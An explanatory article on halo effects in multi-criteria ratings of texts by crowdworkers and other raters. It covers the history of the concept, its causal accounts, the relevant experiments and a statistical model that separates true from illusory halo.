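# Halo effects between criteria when crowdworkers rate one text on several qualities at once

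## What is a halo effect in ratings of text?

A halo effect in ratings of text occurs when a reader's general impression of a text, or one quality of the text, influences the scores the reader gives its other qualities. A reader who enjoys an essay's prose may therefore score its structure higher than the structure deserves. Psychologists have studied the effect for more than a century, mostly in ratings of people such as soldiers and employees. The effect matters for texts because teachers, testing companies and software developers ask people to score one piece of writing on several qualities, then treat each score as separate information. If the halo effect is strong, the scores contain less information than the same number of independent scores would.

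### Criteria and crowdworkers

A criterion is one quality on which someone scores a text, such as coherence or readability. The case for using several criteria is clearest in schools. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, a research report from the testing company Pearson, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) compare giving an essay a single score with scoring its parts separately. A single score is quick to assign, but two raters may disagree because one cares more about ideas and the other about grammar, and the student learns little about what to improve. Scoring each part takes longer but gives the student something to work on.

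People who build language models also use separate criteria, because a machine-written summary can read smoothly and get the facts wrong, and one overall score would hide this. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), which covers evaluations of natural language generation (computer-written text) from 2020 to 2025, gives fluency, coherence, relevance, readability and factuality among its examples of criteria. The evaluation of Russian-speaking language models in *Eye of Judgement* (2025) relies on criteria even more heavily. Most of its scales have only three steps (0, 1 and 2), and its designers expect the number of criteria, more than the detail of each scale, to capture the finer differences between texts, which requires raters to judge each criterion separately.

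Some projects hire experts for this work, but many use crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform, usually without training. Crowdworkers charge little. For one check in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), the researchers recruited workers on the platform Prolific to judge answers to questions, including some answers written by language models that look up documents first. Five workers judged each of 47 answers on seven qualities. The 1,645 judgments cost $204.75 in total, at an hourly wage of $13.40.

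Workers usually answer on a Likert scale, a short row of ordered options. On a five-point scale, 1 is the lowest score and 5 the highest. Other lengths are common too, and the Prolific workers had four options. The numbers put the options in order, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Researchers routinely average the scores as if the steps were equal.

The definitions of the criteria deserve a close look, because everyday words can mislead. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, used four specific criteria:

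- coherence: whether the content connects logically
- organisation: whether the information is orderly and concise
- writing style: whether grammar and notation are correct, spelling included
- readability: whether the text is easy to read

The criteria include an overall one, for the quality of the text as a whole. "Style" here means correctness and has little to do with elegance. The criteria overlap. A text full of spelling mistakes is harder to read, so even a perfectly careful rater will often give it low scores for both style and readability.

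### Joint and separate rating

In joint rating, a worker scores a text on all criteria in a single task. In separate rating, a worker scores a text on only one criterion per task, though the same worker may later do a task for a different criterion.

Joint rating is more practical, mostly because it saves money and time. Scoring five criteria together takes one reading of the text, while scoring them separately takes five. Ito and Kashima, who had crowdworkers rate restaurant reviews and personal profiles both ways, paid two cents to rate one criterion and five cents to rate all five. One score on each criterion therefore cost ten cents per text with separate rating and five cents with joint rating. For a study with dozens of texts and a hundred readers per criterion, joint rating would save five dollars on each text.

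Researchers still ask people to rate a text on several qualities at once. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), participants read machine translations or summaries and rated the language of each on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives. The translation survey had 350 participants and the summary survey had 425. Each text appeared on its own, and participants had to complete every scale before moving on, so their impression of the text was fresh when they gave each score.

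Separate rating weakens this influence but doesn't remove it. Ito and Kashima point out that a worker who sees only the question about organisation can still answer it from a general impression of the text, consciously or not. Workers may also remember a criterion from an earlier task. So separate rating gives scores that are closer to halo-free than joint rating does, and comparing the two may well understate the halo effect in joint rating.

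### Correlation and reliability

Most of the evidence on halo effects consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. If fifty texts are scored for style and organisation, the correlation is positive when texts with above-average style also tend to have above-average organisation. It is 0 when style scores don't help predict organisation scores, at least along a straight line. It is 1 when the fifty pairs of scores, plotted as points, all lie exactly on one rising line.

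To calculate it, one takes each text's distance from the average style score and multiplies it by the same text's distance from the average organisation score. One then adds up these products over all texts and divides by a quantity that reflects how widely the two sets of scores spread, so that the result cannot go beyond 1 or −1. With x for style and y for organisation, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

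r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation formula uses only each score's distance from the average for its criterion, so adding the same amount to every score on one criterion doesn't change the correlation. If a worker always scores organisation exactly one point below style, the correlation is 1, although the two scores are never the same.

When x and y are scores for two criteria over a set of texts, r is the inter-criterion correlation. The same formula also serves for reliability, which is how closely independent raters agree when they score the same criterion. In that case, x and y are two raters' scores for the same criterion, such as organisation. Lai and colleagues calculated reliability for seventh-grade essays scored by raters who had trained and passed a qualifying test. The correlations were between .39 and .55, depending on the criterion and on how many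 criteria the rater had to score. These correlations are low, which means that much of the variation in one trained rater's scores was not reproduced in another's.

Crowdsourcing projects deal with rating errors by collecting several scores for each text and averaging them. Averaging reduces random errors, because one worker's high score tends to offset another's low one, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the workers share. If polished prose leads every worker to add a point for organisation, the average will be a point too high, and the workers will still agree with each other. Good reliability therefore does not rule out a halo effect.

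### Wells and Thorndike

Frederic Wells was the first to describe the halo effect, in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (1907). He asked members of the English Graduate Club at Columbia University to rank ten American authors, including Hawthorne, Poe, Emerson and Thoreau. They ranked them first for general literary merit and then for ten qualities, including charm, clearness, finish, imagination, proportion and wholesomeness. The task took between 35 minutes and an hour, and Wells based his results on twenty sets of rankings.

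Wells measured how much each quality mattered to an author's general standing by how closely the ranking on that quality matched the ranking on general merit. But a close match could also mean that general merit had influenced the ranking on the quality. Graders noticed that they tended to let an author's general position affect the position they gave for a particular quality, especially if they had only a vague idea of what the quality was. Wells wrote that the result might be "a grading of Charm by general merit instead of general merit by Charm".

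Wells thought this error probably played no serious part, except perhaps for proportion, but admitted that nobody could know its extent accurately. The rankings partly support this view. Poe ranked second in general merit, practically level with Hawthorne, but last by a wide margin in wholesomeness, where the graders agreed unusually closely. So people who rated everything in one sitting, starting with general merit, could still judge a quality separately from general merit when they had a clear idea of it. This fits Wells's suspicion that vague criteria are most affected, though one author and one quality are thin evidence.

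The name came from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 examined ratings of military personnel. Raters, in the phrase that Lai and colleagues quote, suffused their judgments of particular features with "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole". Some of Thorndike's figures appear in *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 manual by Bingham and Freyd. One judge had rated 137 aviation cadets on the Army's rating scale, and the scores correlated as follows:

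| Qualities of the cadets | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and physique | .51 |
| Intelligence and leadership | .58 |
| Intelligence and character | .64 |

Thorndike also reported that eight judges' ratings of general ability for officer work correlated with their ratings of flying ability at .67 on average. Bingham and Freyd's explanation is that judges tend to rate a man high on every favourable quality if they like him and low on all of them if they dislike him.

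The figure for physique is the most persuasive of these, because it is hard to believe that a cadet's intelligence and physique are really so closely related. The figure for leadership is much less clear, since intelligent people may make somewhat better leaders. Both conclusions depend on a belief about how strongly the qualities are related in real cadets, which must come from outside the ratings. This is a much bigger problem for texts than it was for Thorndike, because nearly all the usual criteria for texts are plausibly related.

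### True and illusory halo

Psychologists split the correlation between criteria into two parts, true halo and illusory halo. True halo exists because the qualities really occur together in texts. For example, careful writers tend to check their spelling and also plan their paragraphs, so style and organisation will correlate over a set of essays whoever rates them. Illusory halo is the correlation that the rater adds. Only illusory halo is an error, and "halo effect" in the sense of a contaminated score refers to it alone. Proposed explanations for illusory halo are that the rater is influenced by a general impression, is influenced by one striking criterion, or fails to tell the criteria apart.

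Suppose a restaurant review has good style but poor organisation. Its sentences are correct, but the writer jumps from the dessert to the parking and back to the soup. When workers rate the criteria separately, they give the review 4 for style and 2 for organisation. When they rate the criteria together, they give it 4 and 3. The good impression made by the style has raised the organisation score by a point, narrowing the gap between the two scores from two points to one.

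Now suppose that a worker moves every text's organisation score halfway towards its style score. If the two qualities have a true correlation of 0 in this set of texts, and their scores are equally spread out before the shift, the worker's scores for them will correlate at about .71. More generally, a true correlation of ρ becomes √[(1 + ρ)/2], so .40 becomes .84.

A correlation of .71 can also occur without a halo effect. In another set of texts, style and organisation might really correlate at .71, and an unbiased worker's ratings would show that same correlation. Someone who sees only the two correlations cannot tell which worker was biased.

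A low correlation between two criteria does not rule out a halo effect, because random errors in the scores, the kind that make raters disagree, lower correlations. If the errors for the two criteria are independent, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of .50, which is about what Lai and colleagues found, a true correlation of .80 would appear as .40. Lai and colleagues therefore treat an observed correlation as a mixture of the true correlation, halo and measurement error. Halo usually raises the correlation and random error usually lowers it, so the two can cancel out and the observed correlation can match the true one even when the scores are wrong.

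*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than twenty articles on rating quality from three psychology journals and found that one standard practice was to treat higher correlations between criteria as a sign of more halo. Another was to count it as halo when one rater's scores for one person varied little from criterion to criterion. Both patterns can also occur without halo. A text that scores 4 on everything may have had a lazy rater, or it may be fairly good in every respect.

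Saal and colleagues also relay a distinction that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson drew in 1977. On a weak reading of the halo effect, raters use a general impression to fill in missing or ambiguous information. For example, an officer who has never seen a cadet fly has to guess the cadet's flying ability from his general opinion of the cadet. On a strong reading, the impression changes the judgment of a particular quality even though the rater has everything needed to judge it independently. Ratings of text seem to test the strong reading, since the worker has the whole text, although a vague definition of "organisation" would leave some room for the weak one. Nisbett and Wilson thought that only an experiment could demonstrate the strong effect, and that even a high correlation from a single round of joint rating would not be enough.

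## Why would a rating on one criterion change the rating on another?

In 1990, the psychologists Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance set out three causal accounts of illusory halo. The accounts predict different patterns of scores, so experiments can test them. Few such experiments have used crowdworkers, and most of the evidence comes from essay raters and web survey respondents.

### Three causal accounts

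In the general impression account, a rater forms an opinion of the whole text and moves every score towards it. A worker who enjoys a restaurant review gives it good scores for style, organisation and coherence. Kim (2020), who studied Korean raters of English essays, notes that including an overall criterion on the same form may strengthen this effect.

In the salient criterion account, one quality catches the rater's attention and affects the scores for the rest. If a review is full of spelling mistakes, the worker may mark down its organisation as well. The influence runs in one direction, so poor organisation would not lower the score for spelling.

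In the inadequate discrimination account, the rater doesn't distinguish between two criteria, perhaps because their definitions are unclear. A worker who thinks "organisation" and "coherence" mean much the same thing will answer both questions with one judgment. This can happen even if the worker neither likes nor dislikes the text, but it shouldn't happen when the criteria have clearly different meanings.

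A small calculation shows how the patterns differ. Suppose that style, organisation and coherence have true correlations of 0 in a set of reviews, that they vary equally, and that scores contain no random error. In the general impression case, the worker's impression is the average of the three qualities, and each score moves halfway towards it. In the salient criterion case, organisation and coherence each move halfway towards style. In the inadequate discrimination case, organisation and coherence each move halfway towards the average of those two, and style stays where it was. The scores would then correlate as follows:

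| Account | Style and organisation | Style and coherence | Organisation and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General impression | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Salient criterion (style) | .71 | .71 | .50 |
| Inadequate discrimination | 0 | 0 | .60 |

Real scores are harder to interpret because the true correlations between criteria are rarely 0 and nobody knows them exactly. Also, if a worker's general impression depends entirely on style, the general impression account and the salient criterion account predict the same scores.

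Altering the texts would separate the accounts better. Suppose an experimenter adds spelling mistakes to a review and changes nothing else. The organisation score should fall if the worker relies on a general impression or finds style salient, but stay the same if the worker merely confuses organisation with coherence. Now suppose the experimenter instead shuffles the paragraphs and leaves every sentence intact. The style score should fall only if the worker relies on a general impression, because under the other two accounts organisation doesn't affect the style score.

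Psychologists who study ratings of people have disagreed about the general impression account. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994) compared the three accounts of halo in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error* and judged this one the most defensible, though they wanted tests with other rating methods. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) reviewed the research in *Nature and consequences of halo error* and called every major element of the traditional view wrong or problematic, including the idea that halo comes from a general evaluation influencing specific judgments. They also thought that researchers had not managed to separate true from illusory halo, and proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

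### The order of the criteria

If one criterion influences the others, the scores should depend on which one the rater scores first. Kim tested this with 30 essays that learners of English had written about smoking in restaurants. He picked essays that were stronger in some respects than in others, so that a careful rater would have reason to score the criteria differently. Eleven novice raters, all with some training in the scoring guide, scored every essay in three sessions about a week apart.

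The raters used seven-point scales for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They scored the criteria in that order in one session, in reverse order in another and in random order in a third, and Kim varied which session came first. The screen showed the essay with one criterion at a time, and raters couldn't go back to change a score.

| Measure | Standard order | Reverse order | Random order |
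|---|---|---|---|
| Average inter-criterion correlation | .76 | .79 | .74 |
| Average across-criteria variance | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Separation index | 4.68 | 4.36 | 6.44 |

Across-criteria variance is how much a rater's scores for one essay differ from criterion to criterion, so halo should lower it. The separation index estimates how many distinct levels of difficulty the raters' scores show among the criteria. It rises when raters are consistently harsher on some criteria than others. The index was highest with random order, so Kim concluded that random order slightly reduced the halo effect in the group as a whole.

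The other two measures give this conclusion little support. The correlation barely changed, and across-criteria variance was lower with random order than with standard order. The separation index depends on the average score for each criterion, and much of its rise came from organisation, whose average fell from about 3.5 to 3.3. Raters can score organisation more harshly in general and still give higher organisation scores to the essays that made a better overall impression.

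Correlations between content and organisation ranged from .86 to .90 across the three orders, and those between vocabulary and language use from .83 to .86. The other pairs, whose meanings are less alike, correlated at .60 to .74. This is roughly what we would expect from inadequate discrimination. Kim suggests that thinking about one criterion brings similar ones to mind, and that scoring similar criteria in succession strengthens the effect. But content and organisation still correlated at .86 when the order was random, so scoring them in succession can explain only a little of the correlation.

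Some of that closeness was real. Four experienced teachers had scored the same essays one criterion at a time, in sessions at least a week apart. Their scores also correlated most for content and organisation (.61) and for vocabulary and language use (.51), while the other pairs ranged from .23 to .37. The novices' correlations were much higher throughout. But the teachers were also more experienced than the novices, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from scoring the criteria in one sitting.

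Eye-tracking gives some reason to expect that the order of the criteria affects ratings. Paula Winke and Hyojung Lim reported in 2015 that essay raters looked longest at the leftmost criterion in the scoring guide, content, and least at the rightmost, mechanics. But the raters may have looked longer at content because they cared more about it.

In *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, Ballard had 31 novices score the same 20 essays twice, five weeks apart, using two versions of a scoring guide with the criteria in opposite orders. The position of a criterion affected how much attention raters paid to it, how important they thought it was, how much of its description they remembered and how severely they scored it. Criteria at the two ends of the guide were the most sensitive to position. Ballard also found evidence that the first criterion affected severity on the later ones, which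 fits the salient criterion account. A criterion can apparently become salient because of its position on the form, regardless of the text.

### An overall score before or after the specific ones

If the general impression account is right, asking for an overall score first should increase halo, because the rater has to commit to an impression before judging anything else. Singer and LeMahieu (2011) came close to testing this in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*. Experienced teachers scored 257 papers by American pupils in grades 6 to 8 on a six-point scale. One group gave an overall score and then scored six specific criteria, a second did the reverse, a third gave only the overall score, and a fourth scored only the six criteria.

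| Criterion | Specific scores first | Overall score first | Only one type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Voice | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Sentence fluency | 3.09 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| Word choice | 3.06 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Teachers who began with the specific criteria gave scores 0.23 to 0.33 points higher than teachers who began with the overall score, on everything except conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). Singer and LeMahieu think that teachers who go through the criteria one by one keep finding evidence of merit and give borderline papers the benefit of the doubt. Scoring conventions leaves less room for this because it is closer to counting errors.

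Singer and LeMahieu recommend asking for the overall score first, because teachers who did this gave overall scores close to those from teachers who gave no specific scores. This is good advice for protecting the overall score, but it leaves open whether the overall score affects the specific ones. The average specific scores in the overall-first group were close to those from teachers who gave only specific scores, but halo doesn't always change an average. If a teacher raises the scores for the weak points of good papers and lowers the scores for the strong points of bad papers, the changes can cancel out while the correlations between criteria rise. Singer and LeMahieu report averages but not these correlations.

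The group that began with the specific criteria also had only six teachers, compared with 28 in the group that began with the overall score. Some of the difference could have arisen because those six were generous scorers, although their scores for conventions were hardly higher than the other teachers' scores.

The researchers asked eight teachers to think aloud as they scored. One teacher who gave the overall score first said it made her second-guess the others: "I had to remind myself that the scores did not have to match." A transcript from a session where the specific criteria were scored first has two pages of reasoning about those criteria and one sentence about the overall score. In that case the overall score seems to have followed from the specific ones, so a close match between them wouldn't show that a general impression came first.

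### Spelling and confident wording

Some qualities of a text seem to influence the scores for other qualities more than most do. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026), 200 trainee teachers each scored four stories by sixth-grade learners of English on nine criteria, including communicative effect, coherence, vocabulary, spelling and punctuation. The researchers compared the trainees' scores with experts' scores to see where the quality of one feature influenced the score for another. For example, if the experts' spelling score helps predict a trainee's coherence score even after allowing for the experts' coherence score, spelling probably influenced the trainee's judgment of coherence.

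Spelling and vocabulary were the main triggers of halo, and punctuation had a smaller effect. The trainees' scores for communicative effect and for the complexity and correctness of grammar depended mostly on other qualities of the text. This uneven pattern favours the salient criterion account, because a few easily noticed features caused most of the halo. Inadequate discrimination may have contributed too, since communicative effect is a vague idea and trainees may have counted some spelling mistakes as grammar mistakes.

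Trüb and colleagues did not alter the stories, so their result has another possible explanation. If good spellers also tend to write more coherently, and the experts' coherence scores miss some of that coherence, then spelling will predict the trainees' coherence scores even without a halo effect.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and crowdworkers marked the errors. Assertive wording distorted the workers' judgments of errors, including factual ones, and workers preferred the more assertive answers. This is a looser test than editing one quality by hand, because the model-generated versions could differ in more than tone.

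Even so, the result is directly relevant to crowdworkers, and it shows that a quality can influence ratings without being one of the criteria on the form. A worker may mistake a confident tone for a sign of accuracy, or may like the answer more because of its tone and rate it less strictly. Ratings of factual accuracy are particularly vulnerable because workers often can't judge accuracy from the text alone. Nisbett and Wilson's weak reading of the halo effect would apply here, since a worker who doesn't know the facts must rely mostly on an impression.

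### Questions on one screen

In joint rating, workers usually see all the criteria together. Survey researchers have tested whether this kind of layout changes answers, though mostly with questions about people's own attitudes or health. In an influential test published in 2004, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad put eight agree-or-disagree questions in one table, in two tables on successive pages, or on eight separate pages. Answers correlated more highly when more questions shared a page. Respondents with the single table finished in about 60 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for those with separate pages, and were more likely to choose the same option throughout.

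People may expect questions near each other to be related in meaning, a rule of thumb that Lentz and Holleman, in *Research Watch*, summarise as "near means related". A more favourable explanation is that seeing the questions together helps people answer consistently. But two of the eight questions were worded in reverse, so agreeing with them meant the opposite of agreeing with the others. Answers to those two fitted the rest less well in the table, which suggests that some respondents hadn't noticed the reversal.

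Later tests mostly found small effects or none. Toepoel, Das and van Soest, in *Design of Web Questionnaires*, put 1, 4, 10 or 40 questions on a screen and found only modest differences in the correlations. YouGov's *The impact of grid format questions on survey responses* compared questions in a table with questions shown one at a time. Internal consistency, a measure of how strongly answers to related questions correlate, was slightly higher for the separate questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nosek, Sriram and Umansky (2012), in *Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once*, also found no loss of internal consistency when people saw one question at a time.

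Neuert, Roßmann and Silber (2023) tracked respondents' eye movements and found that those answering a question in a table often referred to the questions around it when making a judgment.

The order of questions may matter more than whether they appear on the same screen. Gehlbach and Barge (2012), in *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses*, gave 506 university alumni the same 17 questions on a single screen in one of two orders. The median correlation between similar questions was .51 when they were next to each other and .40 when other questions came between them. An earlier experiment using paper questionnaires with 172 teachers and trainee teachers gave almost the same result (.50 and .39).

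Gehlbach and Barge explain this by anchoring. Someone who has just answered 4 considers whether 4 also fits the next question. If it seems wrong, the person tries 3 or 5 and stops at the first acceptable answer, which is often too close to the previous one. This happens only if the questions seem similar and the person is unsure of the answer. Rating forms for texts usually meet both conditions, since the criteria share a scale and few workers have a firm view on whether a review deserves 3 or 4 for organisation.

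Anchoring is a useful addition to the three accounts because it doesn't depend on a general impression or a striking quality in the text. If raters anchor, their ratings on adjacent criteria should correlate more than their ratings on distant ones. Kim's results are mixed. Organisation and vocabulary were adjacent in the standard order and correlated at .72, more than any other pair with dissimilar meanings, although they had the lowest correlation of any pair among the experts. They were also adjacent in the reverse order, but there they correlated no more than the other dissimilar pairs.

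### Haste

Anchoring saves effort, and so does scoring every criterion by one's general impression of the text. Crowdworkers paid a fixed sum per task have a reason to do both, because they earn more per hour by finishing sooner. If these shortcuts cause part of the halo effect, ratings made quickly should show more of it.

*Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) addresses this question for examinations that raters score on screen. It combines recorded rating times with a mixture Rasch model, a statistical method for detecting ratings that halo may have contaminated. Eckes and Jin (2022) used this type of model in two studies of writing scores, and in one, it flagged three raters for possible illusory halo.

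Quick, similar ratings don't prove that haste caused a halo effect, because a text that really is equally good in every respect is quick to score honestly. Experienced raters may also be both fast and accurate. To show that haste causes halo, an experimenter would have to assign time limits at random and have people rate the same texts under each. Survey studies disagree about which layout is faster. Tourangeau and colleagues found that people answered faster with the table, where answers were more alike, but Nosek and colleagues found that people finished sooner when they saw one question at a time.

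Research on performance ratings suggests that halo depends partly on what is being rated, and doesn't just come from a few careless people. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?* measured how consistently the same raters showed halo from one occasion to another. In the laboratory, the average stability coefficient was only .20 when the behaviour changed, and .18 when the people being rated changed as well. It was moderate when raters saw the same performances again. Kim's data fit this pattern. Two of the eleven novices gave suspiciously uniform scores in all three orders, but they were scoring the same essays each time, so their scores might have been less uniform with other essays.

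### Which accounts fit crowdworkers?

For untrained workers who read quickly, two explanations have the best support. The first is the salient criterion account, in which one noticeable quality affects the ratings of the others. Spelling mistakes and a confident tone are easy to notice on a fast reading, while organisation takes more work to judge. The second is inadequate discrimination, in which raters don't fully separate the criteria. Crowdworkers are likely to confuse criteria because many get only a short definition of each, and Kim's raters gave nearly matching scores for content and organisation even after practising with the definitions.

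The general impression account remains plausible, and Lance and colleagues preferred it for performance ratings. But it is the hardest to establish for texts, because real correlations between the qualities (true halo) can produce much the same pattern of scores.

There is little evidence on crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues showed that a text's wording affects crowdworkers' judgments of errors, but the experiments on criterion order and overall scores used teachers, students or trainee raters, and the layout experiments used survey respondents. Researchers would learn far more by shuffling paragraphs or adding spelling mistakes, then having crowdworkers score every criterion, than by calculating more correlations.

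Comparing joint and separate ratings can test for only some of these causes. Anchoring on the previous criterion should largely disappear when each criterion has its own task. Confusion between criteria should remain, because a worker who thinks organisation and coherence are the same thing will still think so in a separate task.

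## How can an experiment separate contamination from criteria that truly go together?

One round of joint rating can't separate true from illusory halo, but researchers often blame the raters for a high correlation between criteria. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), annotators scored conversations between people and recommendation software on many criteria. For conversations about films, several groups of criteria correlated so closely that they seemed to reflect one overall quality, and the paper calls this a "pronounced halo effect".

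*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. A panel scored ten platforms on nine criteria, and the internal consistency of .98 implies an average correlation of about .84 between criteria. The paper argues that capabilities as different as memory management and protocol support shouldn't correlate so strongly across such different products, and attributes the correlation to the general impression left by the demonstrations. That may be right, but a company with better engineers might build a platform that is better at everything. As with Thorndike's cadets, the argument depends on a guess about the true correlation.

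An experiment can replace the guess with a comparison. A simple model of how a score comes about shows which comparisons work.

### A model of one score

Suppose that each score is a sum of three parts:

score = true quality on the criterion + the worker's impression of the text + independent error

The impression is how much more or less this worker likes this text than it deserves. The error is a slip that affects only one score. We also assume that the three parts are unrelated. Ito and Kashima include a similar impression term in their statistical model of crowdworkers' scores. It varies around the text's general quality plus the worker's usual generosity, and it affects the scores for all criteria.

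Some evidence supports the assumption that impressions are unrelated to true halo, though it comes from ratings of people rather than texts. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found that true halo and halo error were unrelated in performance ratings. Raters' general impressions influenced every criterion about equally, even though the true correlations varied widely. The model is less suitable for the salient criterion account, in which the contamination reaches only some criteria.

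Suppose the true qualities have a variance of 1 on each criterion and a correlation of .50 between criteria, while impressions have a variance of 0.6 and errors a variance of 0.2. These parts are unrelated, so their variances add up, and every score has a variance of 1.8 whether the worker rates the criteria jointly or separately.

The correlation between two criteria with equal variances is their covariance (the average product of their distances from their averages) divided by that variance. The true qualities contribute 0.5 to the covariance. In joint rating, the same impression enters both scores and adds 0.6. In separate rating, the worker forms a fresh impression for each task, so the impressions add nothing:

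- joint rating: (0.5 + 0.6) / 1.8 = .61
- separate rating: 0.5 / 1.8 = .28

Joint rating overestimates the true correlation of .50 because the two scores share an impression. With separate rating, the impressions still vary but no longer match, so they act as extra random error and pull the correlation below .50. The difference between the two results is .33, which is the impression's share of the variance (0.6 / 1.8).

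The correlation between jointly rated criteria can be too high or too low. With the same impressions and errors, a true correlation of 0 would appear as .33, one of .75 would appear unchanged, and one of .90 would appear as .83. Above .75, random error lowers the correlation by more than the impression raises it.

Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotaped performances with very different true correlations between the qualities being rated. Only extreme differences in the true correlation reliably changed the correlation between ratings, and people overestimated the correlation only when it was small. In other studies, ratings correlated less than the true qualities did, which psychologists called negative halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalyses two of these data sets and concludes that an ordinary positive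 halo can produce this result if the ratings are also inaccurate.

### Two indices of halo

Researchers usually measure halo with the mean inter-criterion correlation and the across-criteria variance. For the first, they correlate the scores for every pair of criteria over the texts and average the results. For the second, they calculate the variance of each worker's scores for each text, then average over texts and workers.

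The two are closely linked. If all criteria have the same average score and the same variance, then

across-criteria variance = total variance × (1 − average correlation)

where total variance is the variance of the scores for a single criterion. This is easy to check for two criteria. The variance of two scores is half their squared difference, if one divides by the number of scores minus one. With equal averages, the squared difference is on average twice the total variance minus twice the covariance. Half of that is the total variance minus the covariance, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

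In the worked example, the indices are as follows:

| | Average correlation | Across-criteria variance |
|---|---|---|
| True qualities | .50 | 0.5 |
| Joint rating | .61 | 0.7 |
| Separate rating | .28 | 1.3 |

Oddly, joint rating gives a variance across criteria that is much closer to the true value than separate rating does. A worker's overall impression of the text adds the same amount to every criterion's score, so it cancels out in comparisons between criteria. A worker who likes a review too much will overrate it, but can still see that its style is better than its organisation.

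Other kinds of halo don't cancel out. If a restaurant review's good style raises its organisation score from 2 to 3 while its style score stays at 4, the variance across the two criteria falls from 2 to 0.5.

The two indices can also disagree. If a worker always scores organisation one point below style, the correlation is 1, which suggests extreme halo, but the across-criteria variance is 0.5 instead of 0. The formula doesn't apply there because the two criteria have different averages. If a cautious worker halves every score's distance from the middle of the scale, the across-criteria variance falls by three quarters but the correlation stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at the variance would mistake caution for halo.

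Psychologists have argued about which index of halo to use. Pulakos, Schmitt and Ostroff wanted to drop the measure based on variability because it sometimes contradicts the correlation. Fisicaro and Vance (1994) replied in *Comments on the Measurement of Halo* that neither index is always better, and recommended reporting both unless there is a reason to choose one. Reporting both seems sensible for ratings of text, and adding the averages and total variances would help readers see why the indices disagree.

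Saal and colleagues found two other measures in use. One uses factor analysis to look for a few underlying qualities, or factors, that could explain all the scores, and treats fewer factors as a sign of more halo. It has the same weakness as the correlation, since real qualities can also go together. The other measures how much a particular rater favours a particular person across all criteria, after allowing for the rater's general severity and the person's general standing. In the model above, this is the impression itself, so the second measure is probably better. But it needs several raters for each text, and it can't detect an impression that all of them share.

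### Joint against separate tasks

The most direct experiment randomly assigns workers to rate the criteria jointly or separately and gives both groups the same texts. The true correlation between the criteria is then the same in both groups, so the experimenter doesn't need to know it. If the scores correlate more in the joint group, the rating procedure must be the cause.

Even without a halo effect, the correlation between criteria can be lower when workers rate each criterion in a separate task. Workers who see one question per task may get bored and answer more carelessly, and careless errors lower correlations. Suppose there is no halo effect, the true scores on each criterion have a variance of 1 and correlate at .50, and the error variance is 0.2 in joint rating but 0.8 in separate rating. The observed correlations would then be .42 and .28. To rule this out, researchers should also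 compare how well workers in each group agree with each other on a single criterion. If separate rating lowers the correlation between criteria without lowering this agreement, halo is a better explanation than carelessness.

The experiment can also miss halo that occurs in both groups, because workers may carry an impression from one separate task to the next. In the worked example, if impressions in the two tasks correlate at .50, separate rating gives a correlation of .44 instead of .28, which halves the gap between separate and joint rating.

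This was a real risk for Ito and Kashima, whose workers could do as many tasks as they liked. Of the 549 people who rated restaurant reviews, 137 did both joint and separate tasks, as did 262 of the 589 who rated personal profiles. The researchers released the separate tasks on different days to limit the influence of one task on another. One passage of their paper places the joint tasks after the separate ones, and another places them before. In both accounts, the two kinds of rating took place at different times, and workers chose which to do.

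Calculating across-criteria variance requires at least two scores from the same worker for the same text, so Ito and Kashima left out cases where a worker had rated a text on only one criterion. Every worker in the joint condition qualifies, but in the separate condition only those who came back for another criterion do, and they may be more careful than average, or simply faster. Random assignment, with every worker in the separate group completing all criteria, would avoid this selection problem.

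### A different rater for each criterion

A stricter design gives each criterion to a different worker. One scores the reviews for style and another for organisation, so neither can carry over an impression from one criterion to the other. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015) used a design like this with six groups of raters in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, and Bechger, Maris and Hsiao (2010) took a similar approach.

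The correlation will still be too low, because each worker's private impression adds noise. In the worked example it is .28 again. The same noise lowers agreement between two workers who score the same criterion, so researchers can use that agreement to correct for it. Two workers' style scores correlate at 1 / 1.8, or .56, and dividing .28 by .56 gives the true correlation of .50.

The correction assumes that workers' impressions are unrelated. That is doubtful if some feature of the text, such as confident wording, impresses nearly everyone, which Marais and Andrich call a common rater halo effect. Suppose that half of the impression variance in the example is common to all workers and arises whichever criterion they are scoring. Two workers' scores would then correlate at .44 for different criteria and .72 for the same criterion. The corrected figure would be .62, which includes the effect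 of the shared halo as well as any true correlation between the criteria.

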